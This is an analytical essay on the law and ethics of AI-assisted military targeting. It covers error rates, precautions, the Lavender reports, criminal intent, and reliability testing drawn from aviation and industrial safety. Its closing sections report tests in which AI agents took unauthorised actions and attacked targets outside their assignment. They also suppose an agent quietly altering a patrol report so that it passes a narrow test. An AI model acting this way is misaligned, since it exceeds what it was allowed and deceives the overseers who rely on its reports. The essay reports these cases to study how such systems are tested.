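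The Commission held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, though it did not find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians. Bombs from two separate sorties had fallen on the same neighbourhood. One miss might have been bad luck, but the Commission took the repetition as a sign of poor care, along with the crews' inexperience and Eritrea's failure to act afterwards to prevent a recurrence. The Commission ruled on liability before damages, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission*. It later put a monetary value on the harm at Mekele, according to MyJoyOnline.

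The same Commission refused to treat damage alone as proof of unlawful conduct. In a 2005 award that Pacholska quotes, it acknowledged considerable evidence that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property elsewhere. It did not hold Eritrea responsible for that destruction, because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully.

A report from June 2000 treated a military's success rate as evidence that its precautions were adequate. The prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had asked a committee to review NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, in which aircraft hit a passenger train, a refugee convoy and the Chinese embassy. The committee reasoned that if precautions had worked in a very high percentage of cases, their failure in a few did not necessarily make them inadequate, but it did not specify how high the percentage had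 to be. It recommended against opening an investigation. The report has limited authority because the committee was advising a prosecutor about possible crimes, not judging whether states had broken the law.

Both ways of reasoning apply to an agent whose nominations someone has checked against an independent record. Suppose 2 of its 100 nominations were civilian vehicles. If one was a van half hidden by trees and the other a lorry painted army green, the record looks like the one the NATO committee described and suggests a sound process with occasional failures. If both were ambulances that the agent nominated for the same reason a week apart, the error rate is the same, but the case is closer to Mekele because the army had a week to notice the first mistake.

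A good record also does not excuse skipping a check. The officer who ignored his drone footage may have been right 98 times in 100, but the footage might have shown him that he was wrong the other two times.

### Whether the words require a human mind

The words "decide", "verify" and "expected" describe things people do, and the central dispute is about when people must do them. On what may be called the per-attack reading, a person must judge each attack at or near the time it happens. On the deployment reading, a person only has to decide to use a tested system within set limits.

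The International Committee of the Red Cross defends a version of the per-attack reading. In a passage Jensen quotes, it states that the rules require "context-specific judgements" by those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks. It says that even software that only advises must be designed and used in ways that enable combatants to make those judgments. Greece and Germany have also told the Geneva meetings that the law requires some human control over the selection of targets.

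The Protocol's text supports this view. Article 57(2)(a) is addressed to people who plan and decide on attacks. Proportionality requires a forecast about a particular attack and a judgment about whether the harm would be "excessive", a word with no agreed measure. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen also quotes, suggests that the vagueness may be deliberate, because it lets commanders explain their judgment and others contest it. He doubts that a system could learn such a rule from examples, since that would require precise labels that almost cannot exist. The Protocol also defines a military objective partly by the advantage of destroying it "in the circumstances ruling at the time", and those circumstances can change after a commander launches a drone. For example, a truck that was carrying shells at launch may be carrying refugees by the time the drone finds it.

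Jensen argues for the deployment reading. In his view, Article 57 requires an analysis, and it does not matter who or what performs it as long as it is done properly. He cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be an end in itself. Britain has argued that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki adds that the law puts humans at its centre only because nothing else could apply it when states wrote it.

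Jensen also relies on the negotiations of the 1970s. Switzerland and several other states feared that the phrase "those who plan or decide" would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, but most delegations wanted a single provision to cover every level, including officers in close combat. Jensen infers that the phrase includes the commander who sends an autonomous weapon into battle. That is surely right, but the record also supports the other side. The delegates extended the duty to junior officers because they may have to make grave decisions about civilians on the spot, and a system that replaces these officers takes those decisions away from them.

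His most vivid evidence is the researcher Merel Ekelhof's description of a fighter pilot who attacks through cloud and never sees the target. The pilot has not gathered the intelligence or done the legal analysis, and relies on a briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. Such attacks are routine and lawful, so the person who releases the weapon need not be the one who judges the target. But in Ekelhof's example a targeting cell that included a lawyer had already reviewed the target. The example shows that an army can divide judgment among several people and make it in advance, but not that it may attack a target nobody has considered.

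Jensen and Wood both defend autonomous weapons but disagree about what such weapons do. Jensen expects that a machine might one day apply the rules of distinction and proportionality itself. Wood holds that weapons only execute processes, so the duties always remain with the people who use them. Wood's view limits deployment more strictly. If commanders must form their own expectation of what a weapon will do, they must know enough about the system and the place to do so. Pacholska similarly argues that commanders who cannot foresee that a system will engage only lawful targets cannot meet their obligations. On this account, an open-ended order to hunt for targets anywhere, for as long as the fuel lasts, is unlawful even under the deployment reading.

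Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as one attack. Someone has to "decide upon" each attack, so a two-hour mission against trucks on one road needs only one decision if the whole mission is a single attack, but a decision for every strike if each strike is an attack. The Protocol defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary". Britain, France, Germany and Italy declared when they ratified it that they would assess military advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. The declarations give some support to treating a mission as one attack, but they were about weighing advantage against harm, and an army can weigh a mission as a whole while still checking each target.

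Jensen is right that states have not agreed on a requirement of human judgment, which makes it hard to claim that the law already contains one. But their disagreement doesn't prove the deployment reading. The text requires people to make decisions and forecasts and does not state how long before the strike they may do so. The deployment reading is therefore most plausible for short missions in places where little can change. It becomes less plausible as what the system finds differs more from what the commander knew at launch. Some scholars argue for a further duty to exercise discretion in every attack, but such a duty goes beyond what these articles clearly state.

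### The two readings in the town

Under the per-attack reading, the army may use the agent to nominate vehicles if an officer judges each one on evidence he can examine. Clicking "approve" on a list would not be enough, because the officer would have verified nothing. Linking the agent directly to an armed drone would be unlawful however low its error rate. The staff could work without the agent, but only while they were doing everything feasible to verify targets. If the army had the agent and could use it to catch some of the staff's mistakes, refusing to do so could itself breach the duty to verify. Performance therefore matters under the per-attack reading, as it would not under a purely procedural requirement.

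Under the deployment reading, a commander could send the linked agent and drone to the northern road between two and four in the morning with orders to attack only military trucks. He would need test results from similar roads at night, a reasonable forecast of civilian traffic, and a way to halt the mission if a refugee column appeared. An error rate of 2 in 100 from daytime tests on an empty range would not give him that forecast.

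The commander would also need a reason to leave out the officer. If the trucks will stay parked until dawn and an officer's check would catch mistakes, the duty to verify requires that check under both readings. The readings differ if review makes the results worse. Under the per-attack reading, a person would still have to judge each vehicle, though the army could train better officers or give them better evidence. Under the deployment reading, the officers would not be required, and the duty to minimise civilian harm might oblige the commander to remove them.

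## Deploying a system with a known rate of unlawful harm

Suppose the army in the invented town attacks every vehicle the agent nominates. Each attack on a civilian vehicle may be an honest mistake, because nobody knew that particular vehicle was civilian. But the commander knew from the test results that about 2 in every 100 nominations would be wrong. If the errors are independent, a list of 100 vehicles has an 87% chance of including at least one civilian vehicle, and for a week's list of 500 the chance is above 99.99%. The commander can reasonably believe that any given vehicle is military and still be almost certain that some on the list are not, just as it is reasonable to expect any given lottery ticket to lose while knowing that one will win.

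A mistake usually excuses an attacker because he did not foresee it, but this commander foresaw that there would be mistakes, though not which vehicles they would involve. Bo (2025), a scholar of international criminal law, asks whether armies too often use the word "mistake" to conceal systemic failures in how they choose targets, in a reply to Heller titled *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*.

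### Bystanders and mistaken targets

An attack can kill civilians incidentally or through misidentification. If a bomb dropped on an ammunition truck also kills a family at the roadside, their deaths are incidental harm, which the attacker can expect and must weigh under the rule of proportionality. In a misidentification, the attacker mistakes the family's van for the truck and unknowingly targets the family.

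The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 air strikes by the US-led coalition in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that one in five coalition strikes killed civilians, over 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. In a passage that Just Security quotes, they write that some civilians died because they were near a legitimate target, but many others died because flawed or outdated intelligence led the coalition to mistake them for combatants.

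The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) dealt with both kinds of harm when it tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The trial judgment, *Case No. IT-98-29-T*, requires attackers to first take all feasible precautions to verify that the target is not civilian. They weigh the harm to bystanders only "once the military character of a target has been ascertained". The order matters because destroying a civilian van normally brings no military advantage to weigh against the harm to its passengers. The tribunal's summary of the case, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), adds that the ban on attacking civilians has no exception for military necessity.

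An officer with a 98% reliable nomination does not know that the van is civilian, but he does have some doubt, and Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume in case of doubt that a person is a civilian. If any doubt at all were enough, hardly any attack would be lawful, whoever or whatever chose the target. The Galić judgment avoids this by forbidding an attack on a person when it is not reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant, but it gives no percentage. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty, which in their view does not reflect how armies choose targets.

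It is hard to accept weighing the errors by treating the whole week as one attack, with the 10 civilian vehicles as incidental harm in the destruction of 490 military ones. Those 10 vehicles were themselves targeted, and this approach makes them incidental only by redefining the attack. The same reasoning would allow an entire war to be treated as one attack.

A more legitimate way to include the error rate in the calculation is to discount the expected advantage. If an officer is only 90% sure that an enemy commander is in a house, he should discount the advantage of bombing it by a tenth, but the risk to the neighbours stays the same. An attack that would be barely proportionate if he were certain of the target may therefore be excessive if he is not.

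Armies sometimes manage incidental harm with casualty cut-off values, which set the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer needs a superior's approval. These values don't account for misidentification and can hide how much harm it does. Suppose the cut-off is five and the army bombs 100 houses, expecting five bystanders to die in each. If 10 of the 100 identifications are wrong, the bombs kill 10 people whom the army mistook for fighters, along with about 50 bystanders in houses where there was no fighter to justify any of the deaths. The error rate of 10 in 100 leaves out those 50 bystanders.

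### What a system that is right 95% of the time nominates

The commander's knowledge also depends on which error rate he has been given. Suppose an army screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are lawful targets, with a system that classifies 95% of each group correctly. It marks 95 of the lawful targets, but also 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. Of the 590 people it marks as targets, 495, or about 84%, are not lawful targets.

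Nothing has malfunctioned. The protected people so outnumber the lawful targets that a small fraction of them is larger than nearly all of the targets. With the same system and more lawful targets in the crowd, the result changes completely:

| Lawful targets among 10,000 people | Marked correctly | Marked wrongly | Share of wrong nominations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 32% |
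| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |

A developer who tests the system on equal numbers of soldiers and civilians would get the results in the last row. An army that then used it to search a city for a few fighters would get results like those in the first. For only 2 in 100 nominations there to be wrong, while the system still found 95 of the targets, it could wrongly mark only about 2 of the 9,900 protected people, so its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 5,000.

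A standard should therefore not set its limit on "accuracy", which is 95% in every row. An officer deciding whether to attack a nominated person needs the share of wrong nominations, because it gives the chance that this person is protected. That share has to be measured where the army will use the system, or at least calculated from a realistic estimate of how many lawful targets are there. The false-positive rate is more useful to the people under surveillance, because it gives a civilian's chance of ending up on the list. A standard that limited only the share of wrong nominations would not necessarily keep that chance low. In the last row the share is only 5%, but each civilian's risk is 1 in 20, the same as in the first row.

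A standard should limit both the share of nominations that are wrong and, as the town example showed, the total number of wrong nominations. The share matters more because it bears directly on whether an attack on a nominated person is reasonable.

### The reports about Lavender

The best-known claim that an army acted on a measured error rate comes from Gaza. In *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine published in April 2024, Israeli intelligence sources described an AI system that had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's targets and found it 90% accurate at identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, after which the army approved its sweeping use.

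The extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reports that officers did not have to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the target was male. They did this despite knowing that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

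The Israeli military denies the central claim. According to The Washington Times (2024), it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that its information systems are merely tools for analysts. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems, but judges that the military's use of AI had been more about speed than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

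Lavender reportedly marked people based on data about them, and these accounts do not describe a language-model agent. The case is relevant here because of what the commanders knew, if the sources are right.

The 90% in the report applies to people the system nominated, which implies that 10% of nominations were wrong. That is far lower than the 84% in the screening example, but every 10,000 names would still include about 1,000 errors. The true share of unlawful targets could be higher, because affiliation with Hamas is not the legal test. Hamas also governed Gaza, and a civil servant who belonged to it without fighting or joining its armed wing would remain a civilian.

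The reported 20-second check would not have helped much. Suppose all the lawful targets in the screening example are men, and half of the 495 people wrongly marked are women. If the check removed every woman from the list, the share of wrong nominations would fall only from 84% to about 72%. A check removes errors only if it tests for something that distinguishes wrong nominations from right ones.

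The errors may also have harmed many more people than those misidentified. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, the +972 report described another system that alerted the military when people Lavender had marked returned home, often to their families. If the report is correct, each wrong identification endangered a household, as in the example of the 100 houses.

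### What a commander must know to be guilty

A state can break the law of war without any individual committing a crime. To convict someone, prosecutors must prove the person's state of mind as well as an unlawful attack, and courts disagree about how much awareness of risk is enough.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, distinguishes the two kinds of harm. It is a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, and a separate war crime to intentionally launch an attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause clearly excessive incidental harm. Under Article 30, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person knows of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

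Judges at the court have read this strictly. In the trial of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, they held that awareness of a likelihood or possibility is not enough. They required "virtual certainty" for a consequence that the accused did not want, according to the passage that Case Matrix Network reproduces. The commander in the town is aware of only a 2% chance that any given vehicle is civilian. Even the 84% in the screening example is well short of virtual certainty about any one person.

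A prosecutor could instead point to the whole list, since a week of 500 attacks is virtually certain to hit at least one civilian vehicle. This argument has some force for incidental harm, where the crime depends on what the attacker knows the attack will cause. It is weaker for misidentification, because knowing that some vehicles on the list are civilian, without knowing which, is different from intending to attack civilians, and Bo notes that conduct-of-hostilities crimes require direct intent.

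The ICTY applied a lower standard to Galić. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the Trial Chamber held that this covers recklessness but not mere negligence. It adopted the official commentary's description of a reckless person as someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The tribunal's appeal judges later confirmed this standard in Pavle Strugar's case.

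That description seems to fit anyone who deploys a system with a known error rate. But the Chamber added that, in cases of doubt, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the target to be a combatant. A commander who attacks vehicles that are 98% likely to be military would probably be acquitted, but one who attacks everybody on a list he knows to be 84% wrong would have little defence. The Chamber also held that indiscriminate attacks may qualify as direct attacks on civilians, so using such a list at all could count against him.

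The law gives little guidance between those extremes. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make an autonomous weapon inherently indiscriminate, and finds no agreement among states. A commander may also know a weapon's tested error rate but not the actual risk, because error rates can change between settings.

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap*, Bo (2021) favoured reading the Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians to include recklessness, because this would better cover someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an attack that relies on AI. But she thought that most people working with such systems would escape liability even under this lower standard, because the machine changes what they perceive and understand. An officer who sees only a name and a green light may never know there was a risk to accept. By 2025 nobody had been prosecuted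 for a war crime committed with such a system, but Bo expected courts to move towards standards based on whether the user could foresee and understand the risk.

Commanders may also learn about the errors after the attacks have started. Suppose a patrol reports, halfway through the agent's list, that the agent has begun to nominate school buses, and the commander does nothing. His original order was innocent, so a prosecutor would have to rely on his failure to stop the attacks. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that this is difficult because it seems possible to commit a crime by omission only where the crime consists in causing a result. The grave breach under Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury, but the Rome Statute's crime consists in directing the attack. The commander's failure to stop the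 attacks might therefore be criminal under the Protocol but fall outside the Statute's main crime.

### Whether a known error rate can be justified

The moral question is harder to avoid than the criminal one because it does not depend on what a prosecutor can prove. One approach weighs an attack's expected benefit against its expected harm. Let *B* be the value of killing a fighter, *C* the badness of killing a civilian by mistake, and *p* the chance that the target is a fighter. On this approach, an attack is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently, if *C*/*B* is less than *p*/(1 − *p*).

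By the formula, attacking everyone on a list with 2 wrong nominations in 100 makes sense only if the army accepts that killing a civilian is less than 49 times as bad as letting a fighter go. With 10 wrong in 100, it must be less than 9 times as bad. With the list that is 84% wrong, it would have to be less than a fifth as bad, which hardly anyone could defend.

Someone who thinks only in these terms must lower the threshold when fighters are dangerous enough. If every fighter who escapes will kill ten people, and all lives count equally, the formula permits killing someone who is 90% likely to be a civilian. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) rejects the balancing approach because of such implications. He argues that it ignores the moral difference between killing people and letting them die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. He proposes that soldiers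 may not intentionally kill anyone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant, whatever the benefits. Above that minimum, the certainty they need rises with the harm a mistake would do.

The level of this minimum is disputed. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces Haque's standard of reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, which usually means more likely than not. If that were the only condition, an army could attack the people on a list even if 49 of every 100 were civilians. Above the threshold, the article gives little weight to the difference between killing and letting die, partly on the grounds that Haque counts this difference twice. Both thresholds rule out the 84% list. The agent in the town easily meets the lower threshold and probably meets Haque's too, although Haque could still demand more certainty where attacking has little benefit.

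Another defence is based on the risk each person faces before the attacks begin. Suppose that 5,000 civilian vehicles use the town's roads and the army attacks 50 nominated vehicles a week. When staff choose the targets, about 2 of the 50 are civilian, so each civilian driver's weekly risk is 1 in 2,500. When the agent chooses, about 1 is civilian, and the risk is 1 in 5,000. If these are the only options, every civilian driver, including any the agent later kills, has a reason to prefer the agent.

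This argument works only if the risk is spread evenly. Suppose the agent makes one error a week, and it always falls on one of 50 lorries that happen to be painted army green. Their drivers each face a weekly risk of 1 in 50 and would be much safer if the staff made the decisions. Bo gives real examples of uneven errors. Facial recognition software identifies women and people with darker skin less accurately, and targeting systems may treat regular changes of phone number as one sign that someone is a combatant. People also accept risks from traffic partly because they use the roads themselves, whereas civilians in an enemy town may gain nothing from the campaign that endangers them.

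The defence also relies on the thought that the victims are only statistical, since no particular person is certain to be killed when the commander gives the order. If he learned that the thirty-seventh vehicle on a list of 50 was civilian, he would have to remove it, yet the defence lets him go ahead if he knows only that one of the 50 is. The people in the vehicle have just as much to lose either way, but he can spare a known vehicle and still attack the other 49, while sparing an unknown one may mean giving up all 50 attacks. If the trucks are parked and he could check them in an hour, however, he is choosing not to find out which one is civilian.

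Test records often also narrow down which nominations are likely to be wrong. Suppose the agent made 2 wrong nominations in its last 100, and both were among the 10 it made at dusk. Its error rate at dusk is then 1 in 5, so a commander who knows this cannot justify a dusk attack by citing the average of 2 in 100.

Supporters of such systems can reply that every army already accepts a known rate of error. Commanders know that some bombs will miss and some intelligence will be wrong, and nobody could fight a war if that knowledge alone made attacks impermissible. Heller argues that a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no crime, and that machines matter here only if they make such unpunished errors more common.

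The reply succeeds against the claim that a known error rate always disqualifies a system. As Bo points out, it doesn't justify the rate that armies accept now. Armies may not know what that rate is, and the coalition in Iraq did not acknowledge the rate that Khan and Gopal found. Testing a system gives commanders information they rarely have about their staff, and a chance to find out why the errors occur.

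It would be perverse if a commander who measured his system's error rate were worse off than one who never tested. Yet *I Plead Ignorance* argues that criminal law gives users of autonomous weapons an incentive to remain ignorant of the risks. Even after an incident has killed civilians, they can remain ignorant by choosing not to investigate it. Applying the Rendulic rule would weaken this incentive, because the rule counts information a commander could easily have obtained. An army that has measured an error rate of 2 in 100 would then have to show that it could not feasibly reduce that rate, and an army that has measured nothing could not defend itself by saying that it expected no errors.

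## Setting and proving a numerical reliability target

An army that has to justify an error rate of 2 in 100 needs to know what rate would be acceptable and how much testing would prove that its system meets that rate. Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants have dealt with both problems for decades. They have found it fairly easy to choose a number but very hard to show that software meets it.

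### How aviation and industry choose the number

Aviation regulators sort possible failures into classes by how bad their effects would be. A catastrophic failure would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people aboard. The less severe classes are hazardous, major and minor, in that order. *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia article on guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that the worse a failure's effects, the less likely it must be. A catastrophic failure may happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. The usual limits are once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure and once in 100,000 for a major one.

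The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the one-in-a-billion figure to a limit of one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that, or one per billion hours. This is strict but not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

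The international standard IEC 61508 covers industrial equipment that must act when something goes wrong, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. Suppose that without this system the plant would explode once in 10 years, and that society will accept one explosion in 50,000 years. The system must reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail at most once in every 5,000 times that it is needed. The standard groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) reports that level 1 equipment may fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it has to act, and level 4 equipment in only 0.001% to 0.01%. In the invented town, a filter that removes ambulances from the agent's list would reach level 1 if it missed 2 in every 100, and level 3 if it missed 2 in every 10,000.

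### Why engineers also examine the design

Engineers use design assurance as well as testing to meet these targets. Design assurance is evidence about how people specified, built and checked a system. In aviation, the worst failure that a piece of software could cause determines its design assurance level, from A for catastrophic down to E for no effect on safety. At level A, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and show that their tests exercise that code thoroughly.

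The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) says that a safe design usually needs two or more design techniques. Duplication is a common one. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and nothing can make both fail together, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Testers can measure the failure rate of one pump and calculate the rate for the pair.

Duplication works much less well for software because programs don't wear out. Their faults are present from the start, and every copy has the same ones. Engineers have tried to get around this by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 such versions processed a million inputs. They failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens partly because some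 inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Three agents that run on the same language model would be even less likely to fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours therefore excludes software faults. For software, aviation relies on the development process instead. They were still dissatisfied when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They paraphrased the aviation software guidelines as saying that the probability of failure must be very low, that nobody can prove it is, and that some other, insufficient method will be accepted. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following the practices for a given level proves about a system's failure rate. Meanwhile, targets had become stricter. The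 protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for its counterpart at the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

A good development process justifies some confidence, but less than its advocates tend to claim. Suppose a company has used the same method on nine projects and all nine met their targets. The tenth then has a 10 in 11 chance of success, according to a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for someone with no prior opinion of the method. That leaves about a 9% chance of failure, even if the tenth project closely resembles the others.

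Design assurance is weaker still for a language-model agent. Its developers can review the code that runs the loop and calls the tools. But the agent's choices come mostly from a model whose behaviour emerged in training, so no one can trace the requirement not to nominate ambulances as targets to a line of code. Testing therefore has to provide most of the evidence that an agent is reliable.

### How many clean trials a target takes

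Let *p* be the chance that a system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record became surprising. The usual convention is to count a result as surprising if it would happen only 5% of the time. That gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

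*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean trials (2,995 by the exact formula). Applied to the least demanding end of each safety integrity level, the same arithmetic gives these numbers:

| Safety integrity level | Fails when needed | Clean trials required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
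| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The formula works for hours as well as trials. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. One machine would need some 340,000 years, and 10,000 machines running day and night would need 34. In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a target of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testers with 10,000 copies of a system that just met this target would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

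Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Proving a lower failure rate takes more testing, so a few million miles would be enough for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

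These figures are minimums because they assume no failures in testing. With one failure, testers need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. Even a system that fails on average once in 2,000 trials, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. An army that insisted on a clean record would therefore reject most such systems. If it allowed repeated attempts, it would eventually accept a bad system by luck.

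Finding and fixing faults does not remove the burden of testing either. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing had exposed the common faults early, and the remaining ones rarely caused failures. In one of the programs that Butler and Finelli examined, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target reliability. If the trend in the data continued, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

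Rates near the human baseline are much easier to test. If testers in the town scored about 900 nominations from the agent and 900 from the staff, they would have an 80% chance of confirming that the agent's error rate of 2 in 100 is lower than the staff's 4 in 100, at the usual 5% significance level. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, measuring the agent's rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 96 errors, or about 4,800 scored nominations. A search of a whole city is harder to test. The screening example in the previous section required a false-positive rate of about 1 in 5,000, and showing a rate below that would take a test on about 15,000 protected people in which the agent wrongly marked none.

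An army could test an agent on these cases faster than they would arise in war. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can prove extreme reliability in a system that receives few inputs, if they can run each test much faster than the inputs normally arrive. A flight-control computer handles ten inputs a second, so testing it faster is hardly possible. An agent that nominates 50 vehicles a week could work through years of recorded footage in days. But Butler and Finelli add that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it, and the testers in the town would have to find out what each recorded vehicle was.

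### Failure rates in current agents

Published measurements of language-model agents are still far from the rates in the table. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In June it gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

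METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. But a model still fails one in five tasks of that length, while level 1 equipment may fail at most one time in ten.

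Suppose an agent completes half of all tasks that take a person 16 hours, and is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its failure rate would be as low as 1 in 1,000 only on tasks that take a person less than a minute and a half. This is a rough estimate. Real failures are not spread so evenly, and METR's tasks are mostly about software, so it is a poor guide to how often an agent would misidentify a truck. But it shows how a model can do impressive work over many hours and still be far less reliable than safety engineers require.

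AISI has also counted unauthorised actions. In one set of tests, it found 19 across 10 of 122 runs. That is 8% of runs, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. In September 2026 it compared two OpenAI models in a simulation, with the safeguards against hacking switched off on the newer one. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

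### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula 3/*n* holds if the trials are independent, field conditions match test conditions, and the system stays the same. It also requires that testers can recognise every kind of failure and that nobody is trying to cause one. All of these assumptions are doubtful for a language-model agent.

An agent's trials are not independent because it carries memory from one step to the next. If it decides early in a shift that green lorries belong to the enemy, it may nominate every green lorry until the shift ends. The 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's count show this sort of clustering. They turned up in 10 of the 122 runs, but would have turned up in about 18 if they had been spread at random. Clustering greatly weakens the bound. Suppose 3,000 clean nominations came from 30 runs of 100 each, and errors tend to spoil whole runs. The army then has closer to 30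 trials than 3,000, and it can rule out only a rate of spoiled runs above about 10%.

Conditions in the field also change, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that nobody knows how to test a program in one environment and predict its failure rate in another. An army can reduce the problem by testing in every condition it expects, but each condition then needs its own trials. If only 60 of the 3,000 clean nominations took place at dusk, the bound is 5% for dusk, compared with 0.1% for all 3,000. War also produces conditions nobody expected, such as refugees on a road that only the army used before.

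A central update can correct every copy of an agent, but earlier test results may no longer apply to the updated version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure. An agent can change in more ways than an ordinary program, since its behaviour depends on the model, the written instructions, the tools and whatever it has stored in memory. It would be unwise to assume that a newer model is as safe as an older one, since in AISI's comparison the newer model's rate of out-of-scope attacks was more than four times as high. An army could freeze one version, but it would then have to keep the flaws it found. Otherwise it must repeat the tests after every change, which is feasible if it has a large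 set of recorded cases and a quick way to score them.

The fourth assumption is that testers know what to count. Aviation engineers can divide their allowance among 100 failure conditions because they have listed those conditions. A radar that measures speed can fail in a limited number of ways, but an agent with access to databases, sensors and messages can do almost anything those tools permit. If it nominated 3,000 vehicles correctly but also altered a patrol report to make its picture more consistent, a test that scored only nominations would record no failures. Some outputs, such as a summary of the enemy's intentions, are hard to score as right or wrong.

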